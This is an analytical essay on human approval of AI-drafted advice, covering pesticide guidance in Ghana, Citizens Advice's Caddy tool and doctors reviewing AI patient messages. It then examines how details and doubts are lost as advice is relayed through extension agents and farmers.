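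The system first searches for a stored answer to a similar case. If it finds none, a language model uses the details of the case to query a pesticide database and drafts advice from the results. The model is instructed to recommend only chemicals listed there. A second prompt has it check whether Ghana has registered each product, whether the dose is safe at that growth stage and whether a local ban applies, for instance in a water-catchment district. If the draft fails, the model rewrites it. The officer then marks the draft as verified or modifies it, and the farmer receives the final version with a button for calling the officer.

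Li and colleagues tested the automatic steps on 1,240 simulated reports, using a larger language model as the judge. An answer complied only if it broke none of the safety rules. The drafting model, a small OpenAI model, complied 62% of the time alone. Querying the database raised compliance to 83%, auditing and rewriting raised it to 89%, and the full system with stored answers reached 94%. No officer took part in the simulation, so software alone can remove many of the banned products and wrong doses that a busy officer might miss. But the audit assumes the pest was identified correctly. If the image software confuses two caterpillars, the draft can comply with every rule and still be useless, and only the officer or the farmer can notice.

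### Why 86% acceptance is not 86% accuracy

During training sessions, officers reviewed 135 of the system's drafts. They approved 102 unchanged and edited 14 without altering the substance. They corrected the other 19, some in more than one way. Sixteen of these corrections involved the choice of pesticide or the dose, nine involved safety measures such as protective clothing, and nine involved weeding or scouting for pests. Many added local detail, such as the brand names Attack and Emastar or a dilution rate of 30 to 40 ml per knapsack sprayer.

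Li and colleagues count a draft as correct whenever an officer accepted it, so a wrong dose that an officer overlooked raises the model's score. They conclude from the 116 accepted drafts (86%) that the core recommendations are highly reliable, which would follow if the officers had caught every error.

The size of the problem depends on the catch rate. With p, c and r again standing for the error rate, the catch rate and the wrongful rejection rate, the share of drafts that officers correct is

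p·c + (1 − p)·r.

In Ghana, officers changed 14% of the model's drafts. Assuming they changed only drafts that were wrong, 14% of all drafts were wrong if they caught every error, and 42% if they caught a third. The model may also have done better than 14% suggests, because some of the changed drafts may not have been wrong, such as those that only lacked a brand name. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who considered a model's answers accurate still changed them to sound more natural. Reviewers also make mistakes. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* cites a study of hospital quality measures in which nearly half of the disagreements between a model and human reviewers were human errors.

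The officers' decisions also served as a test of the automated judge, which flagged 16 of the 19 corrected drafts and two of the accepted ones. Li and colleagues count those two as false alarms, but the officers could just as well have missed errors in them. An independent agronomist would need to review both drafts without seeing either verdict to settle the question.

In a survey of the 30 officers in the pilot, 14 (46.7%) agreed that they had noticed the AI making a mistake or giving incorrect advice, nine disagreed and seven were neutral. Li and colleagues describe this as officers noticing problems "in nearly half of the cases", but 46.7% is the share of officers, not of drafts. This result is consistent with the high acceptance rate. If the 30 officers had shared the 135 drafts equally, and one draft in seven needed correcting, about half of the officers would have met at least one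 such draft. Neither the survey result nor the acceptance rate can reveal mistakes that no officer noticed.

### A workload formula that leaves out reading

Li and colleagues also propose a measure of how much work approval demands of officers:

H = (1/N) × Σ [λ₁ · I(mᵢ = modify) + λ₂ · EditMag(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)].

The sum runs over all N drafts. For each draft i, the term I(mᵢ = modify) is 1 if the officer edits it and 0 if not, and the weight λ₁ represents the mental effort of starting an edit. EditMag is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft ŷᵢ into the officer's final text yᵢ, scaled for length. The weight λ₂ sets how heavily those changes count.

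The study reports the two figures used to calculate H, but not H itself. Officers modified 14.1% of drafts and changed an average of 38% of the words in those drafts. Under the formula's definition, the first figure should be 24%, because the 14 drafts that officers edited without changing the substance also count as modifications.

A larger omission from H is reading time. Suppose an officer needs one minute to read each draft and five more to correct a faulty one. The 135 drafts would then take 135 minutes to read and 95 to correct, but H would count only the 95. An officer who approved every draft unread would have an H of zero, the best possible value, so a programme that used H as a target would reward the behaviour it most needs to prevent. Recording how long each draft stays open would be an easy improvement, since it would show the real workload and identify officers who approve drafts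 too quickly to have read them.

### Reusing an approved answer

The system stores approved answers and reuses them when a similar report arrives. It calculates the similarity as

s = 0.6 × (match in location) + 0.4 × (match in description of the damage),

and reuses the stored answer if s is at least 0.83. The crop, pest and growth stage must match exactly, or s is zero. When the location matches perfectly, the descriptions need a similarity of only 0.575. The score has no term for the weather, although the prompt for a new draft includes the forecast. A farmer expecting rain tomorrow could therefore receive spraying advice that an officer approved for a dry week.

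In the simulation, the system answered 739 of the 1,240 reports (59.6%) from its store. It is unclear whether an extension officer (ESO) would see such an answer before the farmer does, because Li and colleagues describe the process in two ways. In their introduction, officers verify recommendations before they reach the farmer, and their discussion of workload describes the system as "presenting ESOs with pre-verified templates." But elsewhere they write that the system serves a matching answer directly and in under a second, which leaves no time for anyone to read it.

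Reusing an approved answer carries a risk whether or not officers see it again. If they do, they have a reason to read it less closely, because a colleague has already approved it. If they do not, a single approval covers every later farmer with a matching report. For example, if an officer approves a draft that doubles the correct dose for armyworm on maize, and 60 more farmers in the district report the same problem that month, the wrong dose goes to 61 farms.

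Reuse multiplies good corrections as well as missed errors, so it affects the average less than this example suggests. If the model repeated the same mistake in 61 separate drafts and officers caught a third of them, about 41 wrong answers would go out. With reuse, there is a one-in-three chance that none go out and a two-in-three chance that all 61 do, which also averages about 41. Reuse does change how soon somebody finds the problem. If different officers judge each draft independently and each catches a third of the errors, on average only two wrong answers go out before the first catch, and the officer who makes it can warn the others. With direct reuse, officers have one chance to catch the error, and if they miss it, discovery depends on the farmers.

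### Planting errors in drafts

Researchers can measure a catch rate directly by putting known errors into drafts and seeing which ones survive approval. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Each doctor reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulated inbox. Four drafts contained a serious error:

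- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Yet 90% of the doctors found the drafts trustworthy, and 75% considered them safe to use.

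Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. An edit is therefore poor evidence that somebody checked the substance. This matters for real inboxes, where doctors edit far more than the Ghanaian officers did. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live pilots seldom used the AI drafts and almost always edited those they did use.

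The experiment was small, and the doctors may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting for a reply. On the other hand, four bad drafts in 18 is a high proportion, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rarer. The published summaries don't include how often the doctors rejected good drafts, so their d′ is unknown.

In another experiment, wrong suggestions misled people who could have managed without them. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were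 categories rather than drafted messages, but the radiologists usually knew the right answer when they hadn't seen a wrong one, which suggests that lack of knowledge cannot fully explain missed errors.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Biro's doctors caught omissions and false statements at about the same rate, even though an omission leaves nothing on the page to object to. The paper also collects results from newer studies of omissions. In one 2026 study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists found an average of 62% of omitted words in reports, though individual scores ranged from 42% to 92%. Missing words are easier to notice than a missing warning because they often leave a broken sentence.

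Fox and colleagues tested AI checkers on medical notes after removing a single fact from each. The checkers usually rated a note with an added or altered fact below the correct version, but did little better than chance when a fact was missing. Rewording the prompt hardly helped. The checkers improved when they first listed every fact from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The two versions of this method found 25% and 37% of the omissions, with false alarms on about 3% and 6% of complete notes. Both had a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2.

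The same technique could help an extension officer. Nine of the 19 corrected drafts in Ghana needed more on safety. An officer asked whether a draft looks right has to remember that it should cover protective clothing and how long to wait before re-entering the field. If the officer had to enter the dose, the protective clothing and the waiting period on a short form, a blank would show what the draft had left out.

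Checking a draft can work well when the reviewer has something to compare it with. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in health care, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. A person checking a transcript can compare it with what somebody said, but a doctor approving advice has to work out what she would have advised and compare the draft with that.

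How reviewers see their job may also matter. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians checked 100 AI-drafted messages for errors and flagged 57, while two automatic checkers flagged 43 and 36. The physicians found more faults in clinical reasoning and fewer in wording. The 57% figure shows how often physicians report faults when their task is to find them, not how often the advice is dangerous, since many of their objections concerned how a clinic should handle the request. A doctor clearing an inbox has a different goal, which is to finish.

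No published study has planted errors in the model drafts that extension officers or advice workers review. A programme could do this cheaply by adding a few made-up reports with flawed drafts to each officer's queue and withdrawing the answers before delivery. Including drafts known to be good would also show how often officers wrongly reject them.

### Caddy: a supervisor between the model and the adviser

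In Britain, the Citizens Advice network of charities uses draft approval with one more person in the chain. Its tool, Caddy, came from offices in Greater Manchester, and the government's AI incubator, i.AI, helped develop it for wider use. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes the steps. An adviser helping a client with, say, a benefits claim types a question into the office chat. Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's own guidance and drafts an answer with links. A supervisor can edit the draft or add context before pressing thumbs up or thumbs down. The adviser receives the approved answer and explains it to the client in their own words.

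The supervisor probably knows the rules better than the adviser but has not spoken to the client. The adviser, who has, may notice that the answer assumes the wrong kind of tenancy. But by then the supervisor has approved the answer, and a trainee may hesitate to question it. Vague queries from advisers also limit what the supervisor can catch, because Caddy gave worse answers to them.

The government's trial summary, *Caddy*, reports a randomised controlled trial in which 80% of the responses were good enough to pass to advisers without changes. Caddy's answers took about four minutes, including the supervisor's check. Stanford Law School puts the previous time at ten minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue. According to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*,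 the results came from more than 1,000 calls, and advisers themselves reported whether issues were resolved.

Random assignment makes it likely that Caddy caused the rise in confidence, but confidence would rise whether the approved answers were right or wrong. Stanford Law School treats the 80% as the share of correct answers, which raises the same problem as the Ghanaian figure. Testing accuracy would require a specialist to review a sample of approved answers without knowing which ones the supervisors had edited.

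*Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, from the British debt charity Money Advice Trust, reports similar figures for letters that confirm what an adviser told a client. Advisers judged over 45% of some 500 AI-drafted letters ready to send and thought another 47% needed only two or three minutes of editing. Approval may be more reliable for these letters than with Caddy, because advisers can compare a letter about their own conversation with what they remember saying.

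### Time pressure and queues

Citizens Advice built Caddy partly because supervisors could not keep up with trainees' questions. Caddy writes the answers faster, but a supervisor still has to check each one, and a small increase in demand can make the wait much longer. The simplest model of a queue assumes that questions arrive at random and that some take longer to check than others. In that model, if a supervisor can check k drafts an hour and q arrive, the average delay in minutes, including the check, is 60 / (k − q).

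| Questions per hour | Average delay with five-minute checks | Average delay with four-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 11 | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |

At 11 questions an hour, a supervisor who spends one minute less on each draft cuts the delay from an hour to a quarter of an hour. Advisers and clients notice the shorter wait at once, but they won't notice the weaker check unless an answer proves wrong, and perhaps not even then. A conscientious supervisor may also decide that a quick answer helps clients more than a thorough one that arrives after they have hung up.

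The same pressure would be severe in Ghana if many farmers used the app. The 30 officers support an average of 1,481 farmers each, although a few very large caseloads inflate that average. If each farmer sent one report during the five-month main season, an officer with the average caseload would receive about 14 drafts every working day. The reports would also cluster, because armyworm attacks many farms in the same weeks. The training sessions had only four or five drafts per officer, so they did not test approval under those conditions.

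*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals, found that they verified an average of 70% of the text AI drafted for them, and that those who trusted the tools more checked less. Some may have focused on the passages most likely to be wrong, which would be a sensible use of limited time, but the survey could not distinguish them from those who were complacent.

Drafts do not always save time. A Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add to the editing (Patient Care Online, *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies*, 2026). Large time savings from approving drafts therefore call for caution. Some of the saving comes from typing less, which does not harm the recipient, but some may come from thinking less about the case.

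Letting some answers skip review would also shorten the queue. Advisers in the Caddy pilot asked to approve low-risk answers themselves, and Citizens Advice began exploring this for experienced staff. It also planned a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor's review. In March 2025, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice called the supervisor's check a crucial safeguard but confirmed plans to automate responses that were consistently correct (SCVO, *Building Caddy*, 2025). i.AI's later page *Building better frontline services* reports that Caddy is in more than 40 offices, with over 70 on the waiting list, and describes it as sending responses for human checks "when needed". Supervisors checked every answer in the trial, so its results may not apply to a version with fewer checks.

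### One approver or two

No published study compares one approver with two for AI-drafted advice. How much a second approver could help depends on whether the two people miss the same errors. If each independently catches a third of the errors and either can stop a draft, together they catch 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. If instead half of the errors are ones neither person could spot without looking something up, and each independently catches two-thirds of the rest, each still catches a third overall, but together they catch only 44%. Adding more approvers could not raise that above 50%.

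Either person may also check less carefully, the first because someone else will look and the second because the first has approved the draft. Two approvers reject more good drafts than one. If each wrongly rejects 15% of good drafts and they review independently, together they would stop 28%. Requiring two approvals doubles the checking work, so unless the programme hires more staff, both will be under pressure to read faster to keep up with the queue.

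Having two people with different knowledge check a draft is more promising than using two with the same training. Caddy comes close to this, since the supervisor knows the rules and the adviser knows the client. But the adviser must feel free to send an approved answer back. In Ghana, an officer who can inspect the field could work with a pesticide specialist who checks doses against the label.

A second approval is most useful before an answer is stored for reuse, because an error in a stored answer can reach many people. Reusing answers can save enough reviews to make up for the extra ones. In the Ghanaian simulation, the system wrote 501 new answers and reused old ones 739 times. Having two officers independently check each new answer would take 1,002 reviews, fewer than the 1,240 needed for one officer to check every reply once.

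## What is lost when advice is passed on

Advice that passes a worker's checks can still change before the recipient hears it. The Ghanaian system avoids this by sending the officer's final text straight to the farmer's phone. But an adviser at Citizens Advice puts the approved answer into their own words for the client, and a support agent in Malawi who looked something up the night before has to rely on memory.

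Suppose a chatbot tells an extension agent that the caterpillar in a blurred photograph is probably fall armyworm. It recommends 35 ml of a pesticide per knapsack sprayer, gloves, and a two-week wait before harvest. The agent tells the farmer that her crop has armyworm and that she should spray with two capfuls. He has left out the gloves and the wait, and the dose is right only if the cap holds about 17 ml. He has also left out the "probably", so she doesn't know that the diagnosis is uncertain. If the local language has one word for several kinds of caterpillar, translation also removes a distinction that might have led her to question the diagnosis.

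Economists have measured such losses in farming advice and in voice messages between strangers. The main point usually got through, but details and doubts often did not.

### Six questions about a planting pit

In *Limited Attention and Information Loss in the Lab-to-Farm Knowledge Chain*, Niu and Ragasa (2017) followed advice on pit planting from researchers to farmers in Malawi. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, describes pit planting as sowing seeds in shallow pits that retain moisture. The method requires labour rather than money, so a lack of cash is less likely to explain why farmers get it wrong.

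In 2016, interviewers asked extension agents, lead farmers and other farmers the same six questions about pit planting: how wide the pits should be, how deep, how far apart, how to arrange them, whether to use fertiliser, and which type. Researchers supplied the correct answers but were not tested. The analysis covers 1,243 farmers who had heard of pit planting, 283 of them lead farmers. Niu and Ragasa matched agents, lead farmers and other farmers who worked or lived in the same areas.

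| Group | Average score out of 6 | Share of the previous group's score |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 (by definition) | |
| Extension agents | 4.35 | 73% |
| Lead farmers | 3.79 | 87% |
| Other farmers | 3.69 | 97% |

More than 90% of the loss occurred at the first two steps, from researchers to agents and from agents to lead farmers. The small gap between lead farmers and other farmers could be due to chance. No agent answered all six questions correctly, although some farmers did.

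The scores do not show that lead farmers taught their neighbours well. Ragasa's *Selective Attention and Information Loss in the Lab-to-Farm Knowledge Chain*, a later version of the study, cites national surveys in which only 1 to 3% of households reported getting advice from a lead farmer. Both groups may have learned from the radio or village meetings. Nineteen of the other farmers had received advice directly from an extension agent, and they averaged 4.53, against 3.62 for the rest. (The study's table swaps the two labels, so the figures here follow its text.) But the group is small, and keen farmers may be more likely to seek out an agent.

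A good chatbot could help most at the first link, by giving every agent the researchers' figures. If agents then scored six out of six and the same share of the score was lost at each later link as before, other farmers would average about 5.1 instead of 3.7.

### Which details disappeared

Scores differed widely between questions, which the averages do not show. The table gives each group's median answer, in centimetres, to the three questions about size and spacing.

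| Detail | Correct range | Extension agents | Lead farmers | Other farmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width of a pit | 15–50 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Depth of a pit | 5–15 | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| Distance between pits | 50–100 | 70 | 60 | 35 |

Niu and Ragasa's appendix reverses the ranges for width and depth, but only this version fits the scores. Of all farmers, 84% were right about width, 38% about distance and 22% about depth. At least 80% answered each of the other three questions correctly.

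Farmers did worst on depth, but the agents were even further from the researchers' range. No agent gave a figure below 15 cm, the top of that range, so only those who said exactly 15 were right. The problem began before the agents spoke to any farmer, because they had either never learned the researchers' range or learned a different figure. Ragasa notes that many organisations advise farmers in Malawi and that nobody certifies agents or controls the quality of their advice.

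The distance between pits is the clearest example of a detail that was gradually lost as the advice was passed on. The agents' typical answer was well within the range, the lead farmers' was a little lower, and the other farmers' was half the agents'. A farmer who halves the distance in both directions has to dig about four times as many pits.

### Selective attention

Niu and Ragasa explain the losses with a theory of selective attention drawn from the work of Schwartzstein and his colleagues. Attending to each of a technique's many details takes time and mental effort, so farmers attend to those they expect to raise yields enough to be worth the effort.

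Once a farmer has dismissed a detail, experience may not correct the mistake. A farmer who thinks spacing is unimportant will not compare the harvests from wide and narrow spacing, even if both are growing in the same field. The theory predicts that such a farmer will change only when someone points out the detail, for example in a short summary. Similarly, a worker who thinks the wait before harvest is unimportant may read a hundred chatbot answers that mention it and never pass it on.

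The evidence from Malawi supports the theory only weakly. Farmers who had received advice on pit planting from an agent scored 0.39 points higher than other farmers, or 0.23 points higher after adjusting for schooling, wealth and other sources of information. When Niu and Ragasa examined each question separately, farmers advised by government agents did clearly better only on the question about distance, which they were 12 percentage points more likely to answer correctly. Niu and Ragasa conclude that farmers take in only some of what they hear.

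But distance was also the only question that most agents got right and most farmers got wrong. Agents could not teach the correct depth because they did not know it, and most farmers already knew the other four answers. The result would look much the same even if farmers had listened carefully to everything. Ragasa names width and arrangement as the details farmers most often ignore, but this does not match the scores in the 2017 version.

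### Forecasts passed on by voice message

In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (first circulated as "Lost in Transmission"), Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) recorded what people said when they passed information on, which a survey cannot show.

They recruited 540 people in the United States to listen to two spoken forecasts, one about house prices in an unnamed city and one about the revenue of an unnamed retailer. Each forecast lasted between 60 and 90 seconds. The participants then recorded voice messages passing the forecasts on. Graeber and his colleagues varied two things independently:

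- the level, meaning whether the speaker predicted a rise or a fall
- the reliability, which they conveyed through phrases such as "definitely" or "possibly", and in some recordings also through the speaker's fluency, sources and credentials.

Participants could win $20, and were most likely to win if their message changed listeners' beliefs as much as the original did. Another 1,510 people then heard either an original or a retelling. They estimated what the forecaster had predicted and how reliable the prediction was, and gave their own forecast.

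The researchers measured the loss by comparing how far apart listeners placed the high and low forecasts. The gap was 1.37 standard deviations for those who heard the originals and 0.88 for those who heard retellings, a loss of about 35%. The corresponding gap for reliability fell from 1.18 to 0.12, a loss of 90%. *The transmission of reliable and unreliable information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2026), a newer version of the paper, reports that the loss of reliability was more than twice the loss of the claim itself across several payment schemes.

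Retelling made unreliable forecasts seem more reliable and reliable ones less so. People who heard the originals changed their own forecasts about twice as much in response to a reliable speaker as to an unreliable one, while people who heard retellings responded about equally to both.

Neither longer messages nor numbers solved the problem. Only about a fifth of the messages of 200 to 300 words, which were longer than the originals, clearly mentioned reliability. In another experiment, the speakers gave a percentage forecast and said they were 10% or 90% confident. About 45% of the messages repeated the forecast figure and 25% repeated the confidence figure. Listeners lost 13% of the information about level but still lost 89% of the information about reliability.

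### Why the doubts go missing

Reliability had not come to mind while the participants were talking, even though they thought it mattered and could remember it. They were asked how much passing on each kind of information would improve their chances of a bonus, and their average ratings were 71% for level and 68% for reliability. When the researchers asked them afterwards, they could judge the original speaker's reliability as well as people who had just heard the recording.

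Graeber and colleagues suggest two reasons why doubt is lost when information is passed on. First, listeners hardly ever ask how certain the information is or where it came from. In a large collection of everyday British conversations, a language model identified 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only secondhand, and only two of them asked about either. Second, expressions of doubt sound alike. "Maybe" could apply to any forecast, so it is harder to recall than an argument about building permits that is specific to one.

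An extension agent could lose less information than these participants did, because she knows the subject, can reread the answer, and will meet the farmer again. But she may also have a longer answer to pass on and a group waiting for her to finish.

### Losses over several links

When advice passes through several people, the losses multiply. If s₁ is the share of a certain kind of information that the first person passes on, s₂ the share that the second passes on, and so on, the share that survives n links is

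S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

Suppose an extension agent tells a lead farmer what the chatbot advised, and the lead farmer tells a neighbour. If each passes on an instruction 80% of the time, the neighbour hears it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If each passes on a caveat 40% of the time, the neighbour hears it only 16% of the time.

If everyone who hears the caveat also hears the instruction, the caveat reaches half of the lead farmers who hear the instruction (40 out of 80) but only a quarter of the neighbours who hear the instruction (16 out of 64). The other three-quarters of these neighbours get an instruction that sounds complete.

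These percentages are illustrative, but real losses can be as large. *Filtered Social Learning* (Niehaus, 2011) cites a 1972 study by Sinha and Mehta in which farmers received information about irrigation and discussed it with others, who picked up 28% of it on average. Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015), in *Treasure Hunt*, gave imperfect clues to members of a real social network. The clues travelled at most two steps and became less accurate along the way.

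The formula assumes that nobody restores what an earlier person left out. In practice, people can restore general precautions. A lead farmer who knows that pesticide burns the skin will mention gloves whether or not the agent did. But a doubt about one particular answer is lost once someone leaves it out, because nobody further along knows that the photograph was blurred.

### Why hedges protect recipients less

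A model's hedges help the user decide which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 diagnoses, 50 confidently and 50 with hedges, and that 45 of the confident ones and 30 of the hedged ones are right. If a farmer uses the chatbot herself, acts on the confident diagnoses and has somebody examine the animal or plant in the other cases, she will act on five wrong diagnoses.

Recipients who hear all 100 diagnoses in the same tone cannot do this. If they follow every one, they will act on 25 wrong diagnoses. If they doubt every one, they will delay treatment in the 75 cases where the diagnosis was correct, including the 45 where the chatbot expressed confidence. Training a model to express doubt accurately may therefore help recipients much less than tests with direct users suggest.

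The hedge can still protect a recipient if the worker acts on it. An agent who reads that the photograph was blurred can check the caterpillar in the field, and the farmer benefits without hearing about the doubt. A tool could encourage this by replacing "probably armyworm" with an instruction to look for the pale upside-down Y on the caterpillar's head before spraying. If Graeber and colleagues are right about memory, a worker should find the instruction easier to recall and pass on than "probably", but their experiments did not test this.

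### Sharing only what seems worth sharing

Niehaus treats these losses as choices rather than lapses. In his model, knowledge consists of separate pieces that a person either has or lacks. People face the same problem one after another, and each learns from somebody who faced it earlier. They all value knowledge in the same way, extra knowledge never makes anyone worse off, and explaining a piece takes time and effort.

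If the listener starts with knowledge k₀ and ends with k, the two people choose k to maximise

V(k) − c · (k − k₀).

V(k) is the value of what the listener ends up knowing, and the second term adds up the effort, c, of explaining each new piece. The speaker shares a piece of knowledge only if it is worth more to this listener than the effort of explaining it, and does not consider the people the listener will talk to later.

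Niehaus's main result is that the effect of this filtering depends on how the pieces of knowledge interact. If the value of each piece does not depend on the others, sharing what is worthwhile for the listener is also best for everyone further along. Problems arise when one piece can replace another. In his example, three farmers know pest treatments that cost $4.50, $5.25 and $6 respectively, and explaining a treatment costs $1. The first farmer does not tell the second about the $4.50 treatment because it would save her only 75 cents, and the second does not tell the third about the $5.25 treatment for the same reason. If the second farmer had learned the $4.50 treatment and passed it on, the third would have gained 50 cents after the cost of the explanation, twice the 25 cents the second would have lost by learning it.

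Other knowledge is useful only in combination. To decide whether spraying is worthwhile, a farmer may have to recognise insect eggs and do arithmetic. A farmer who can recognise the eggs has no reason to explain them to a neighbour who can't do the arithmetic, so the neighbour never passes the explanation on to a third farmer who can. Making communication cheaper eventually solves the problem of the three treatments, but it may not solve this one, because even a free phone call isn't worth making if the listener lacks the other skill needed to use the information.

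The model predicts that a worker with a long AI answer will pass on what helps the person she is advising and drop the rest. It also predicts that she will drop more when the meeting is short, because each minute is then worth more. If a farmer has nothing to measure pesticide with, she may leave out the exact dose, and his neighbour, who owns a measuring jug, will not hear it from him. Giving out measuring cups could therefore spread accurate doses more than a faster chatbot would.

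The voice message experiments contradict part of Niehaus's account. His speakers weigh up each piece of information, whereas many of Graeber's participants left out information they considered valuable. Selective relay, in which a worker passes on only part of the advice, probably results from both choice and inattention. Niehaus also assumes that speakers act for the listener's benefit, which omits rewards for passing advice on and fear of blame if the advice fails.

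### When leaving things out improves advice

Niehaus points out that some filtering is valuable, because it would be wasteful for people to tell each other everything they know. A worker who leaves out a product that no local shop sells saves the recipient a wasted trip and leaves more time for advice the recipient can use. If a farmer will remember only three things, an agent who chooses the three most important will do better than one who reads out ten.

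Some caveats should be dropped. If a chatbot ends every answer by suggesting that people consult an expert, the suggestion does not help anyone tell a doubtful answer from a sound one.

*Supporting Contraceptive Decision-Making in the Intermediated Pharmacy Setting in Kenya* (2025) makes a similar case for human intermediaries, citing research in which they adapted to needs that a technology's designers had not expected. It also cites evidence that intermediaries' backgrounds and motives affect how they do the job. A worker who leaves a vaccine out of the advice because she thinks a family is too poor may be wrong about what they would borrow or sell to pay for it.

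Cost is a particularly bad reason for dropping a precaution. A frontline worker may leave out gloves because the farmer cannot afford them, but still recommend the pesticide that makes them necessary. The farmer would be better off with a different treatment, or at least knowing that this one is dangerous to handle. Workers can safely drop an optional extra, but the rest of the advice may no longer be good without the precaution.

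### The missing measurement for AI advice

No published study appears to compare an AI model's advice to a frontline worker with what the worker then told the recipient. The experiments with village health workers in Rajasthan and clinic staff in Kano stopped before any advice reached a patient. In 60 Decibels' survey, seven in ten farmers said they had applied FarmerChat's recommendations in the previous 30 days, but that figure does not measure how much of the advice reached the people they shared it with.

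Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* describes tests running from 2025 to 2027 in India and Kenya, where researchers watch farmers and extension agents use FarmerChat in the field and note what they ask and what confuses them. During these tests, researchers could also record, with the farmers' permission, what the agents say next and compare it with the chatbot's answer. A week later, they could ask the farmers about the dose, the timing and any warnings, much as Niu and Ragasa asked about pits, to distinguish what the agent left out from what the farmer forgot.

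### Reminders and recordings

To test one remedy, Graeber and colleagues had participants confirm, just before recording, that they had to pass on both level and reliability, and displayed a reminder in large red type while they spoke. Nearly 80% of the messages mentioned reliability. The loss of reliability information was 39%, compared with 65% among people who had the same incentives but no reminder. Listeners judged the unreliable forecasts about as accurately as people who had heard the originals, which is encouraging for attempts to pass on warnings. But the loss of information about level rose from 40% to 53%, perhaps because talking about reliability left less room for the forecast itself.

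A chatbot could show a similar reminder beside its answer. The reminder might displace part of the instruction, so it would make most sense for answers that carry a serious warning or are unusually uncertain.

Recipients could also prompt the worker by asking how sure the chatbot was. In the British conversations, people were more likely to express certainty or doubt when the question hinted at either. In the main experiment, participants who heard certainty or doubt expressed in one forecast were about 10 percentage points more likely to mention reliability when they passed on the other forecast. Nobody seems to have tried teaching farmers or patients to ask how sure the chatbot was.

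Another option is to send the recipient a written or recorded copy. The voice message experiment supports this indirectly, since people who heard the original recording could tell reliable forecasts from unreliable ones much better than those who heard a retelling. Niu and Ragasa suggest giving farmers a one-page handout or short video with a checklist of details, but they did not test this. No trial appears to have measured the effect of sending recipients a copy of AI advice alongside a worker's visit.

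A copy gives each piece of information a second chance. If the worker passes on a share w and the recipient picks up a share m from the copy independently, the share that gets through is

1 − (1 − w) × (1 − m).

If recipients take in half of what is on the recording, an instruction that the worker passes on 80% of the time would reach them 90% of the time, and a caveat that she passes on 40% of the time would reach them 70% of the time. The gain would be smaller if the people who skip the recording also heard the least from the worker.

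Many recipients could not play a recording at home. In a village like Ndodo, an agent would have to play the voice note during the meeting or leave a printed sheet for somebody to read aloud. If the tool sends the model's answer to the farmer automatically, the farmer will have a wrong dose in writing even though the worker has just corrected it. The tool should therefore send the copy after the worker has finished, and include her corrections.

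## Which messengers pass advice on, and why

Advice also fails to reach people because passing it on takes work and mostly benefits somebody else. A worker with a good answer on her phone still has to walk to the farm, explain it and come back to check on the crop. Economists have run several large field experiments on what motivates people to do this work. The messengers in these experiments passed on advice from human experts, so applying the results to AI advice requires some inference.

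### Why extension services underperform

Anderson and Feder (2004), in *Agricultural Extension*, drew on decades of World Bank projects to explain why public advisory services so often disappoint. Much of their explanation concerns the motives of the agents who advise farmers. A harvest depends on rain, prices and credit as well as advice, so nobody can say how much of a good year is due to the agent. Managers therefore count visits, staff and money spent instead of measuring results. Agents answer to those managers, although farmers are "the only ones who can easily observe the quality" of the service.

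An agent in this position gains little by visiting more farmers or keeping her knowledge up to date. She has more reason to do work that somebody checks or pays for, such as processing loan applications, collecting statistics or selling farm supplies on commission.

Closer supervision did not solve the problem. Between 1975 and 1995, the World Bank promoted Training and Visit in more than 70 countries. Under this system, agents visited selected "contact farmers" on a strict two-week timetable, and those farmers were supposed to teach their neighbours. It cost 25 to 40% more than the systems it replaced. Supervisors could check whether an agent had turned up, but not whether the advice was any good, and agents often ran out of new things to say. Most of these systems collapsed, usually after the Bank's funding ended.

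Agricultural extension sometimes succeeds. Anderson and Feder cite a review of 289 studies of agricultural research and extension that found a median annual return of 58% on extension spending. They also warn that such estimates are fragile. Early evaluations in Kenya reported remarkably high returns, but a later one with better data found no measurable effect on productivity.

An AI tool would help with some of these problems. An agent with a chatbot need not run out of new things to say, and a specialist who reads the log can see whether she asks sensible questions. But the log doesn't show what, if anything, she then tells the farmer. The number of queries, one of the Ulangizi pilot's main results, measures activity, like the number of visits. An agent whose manager judges her by her query count could type in questions at home.

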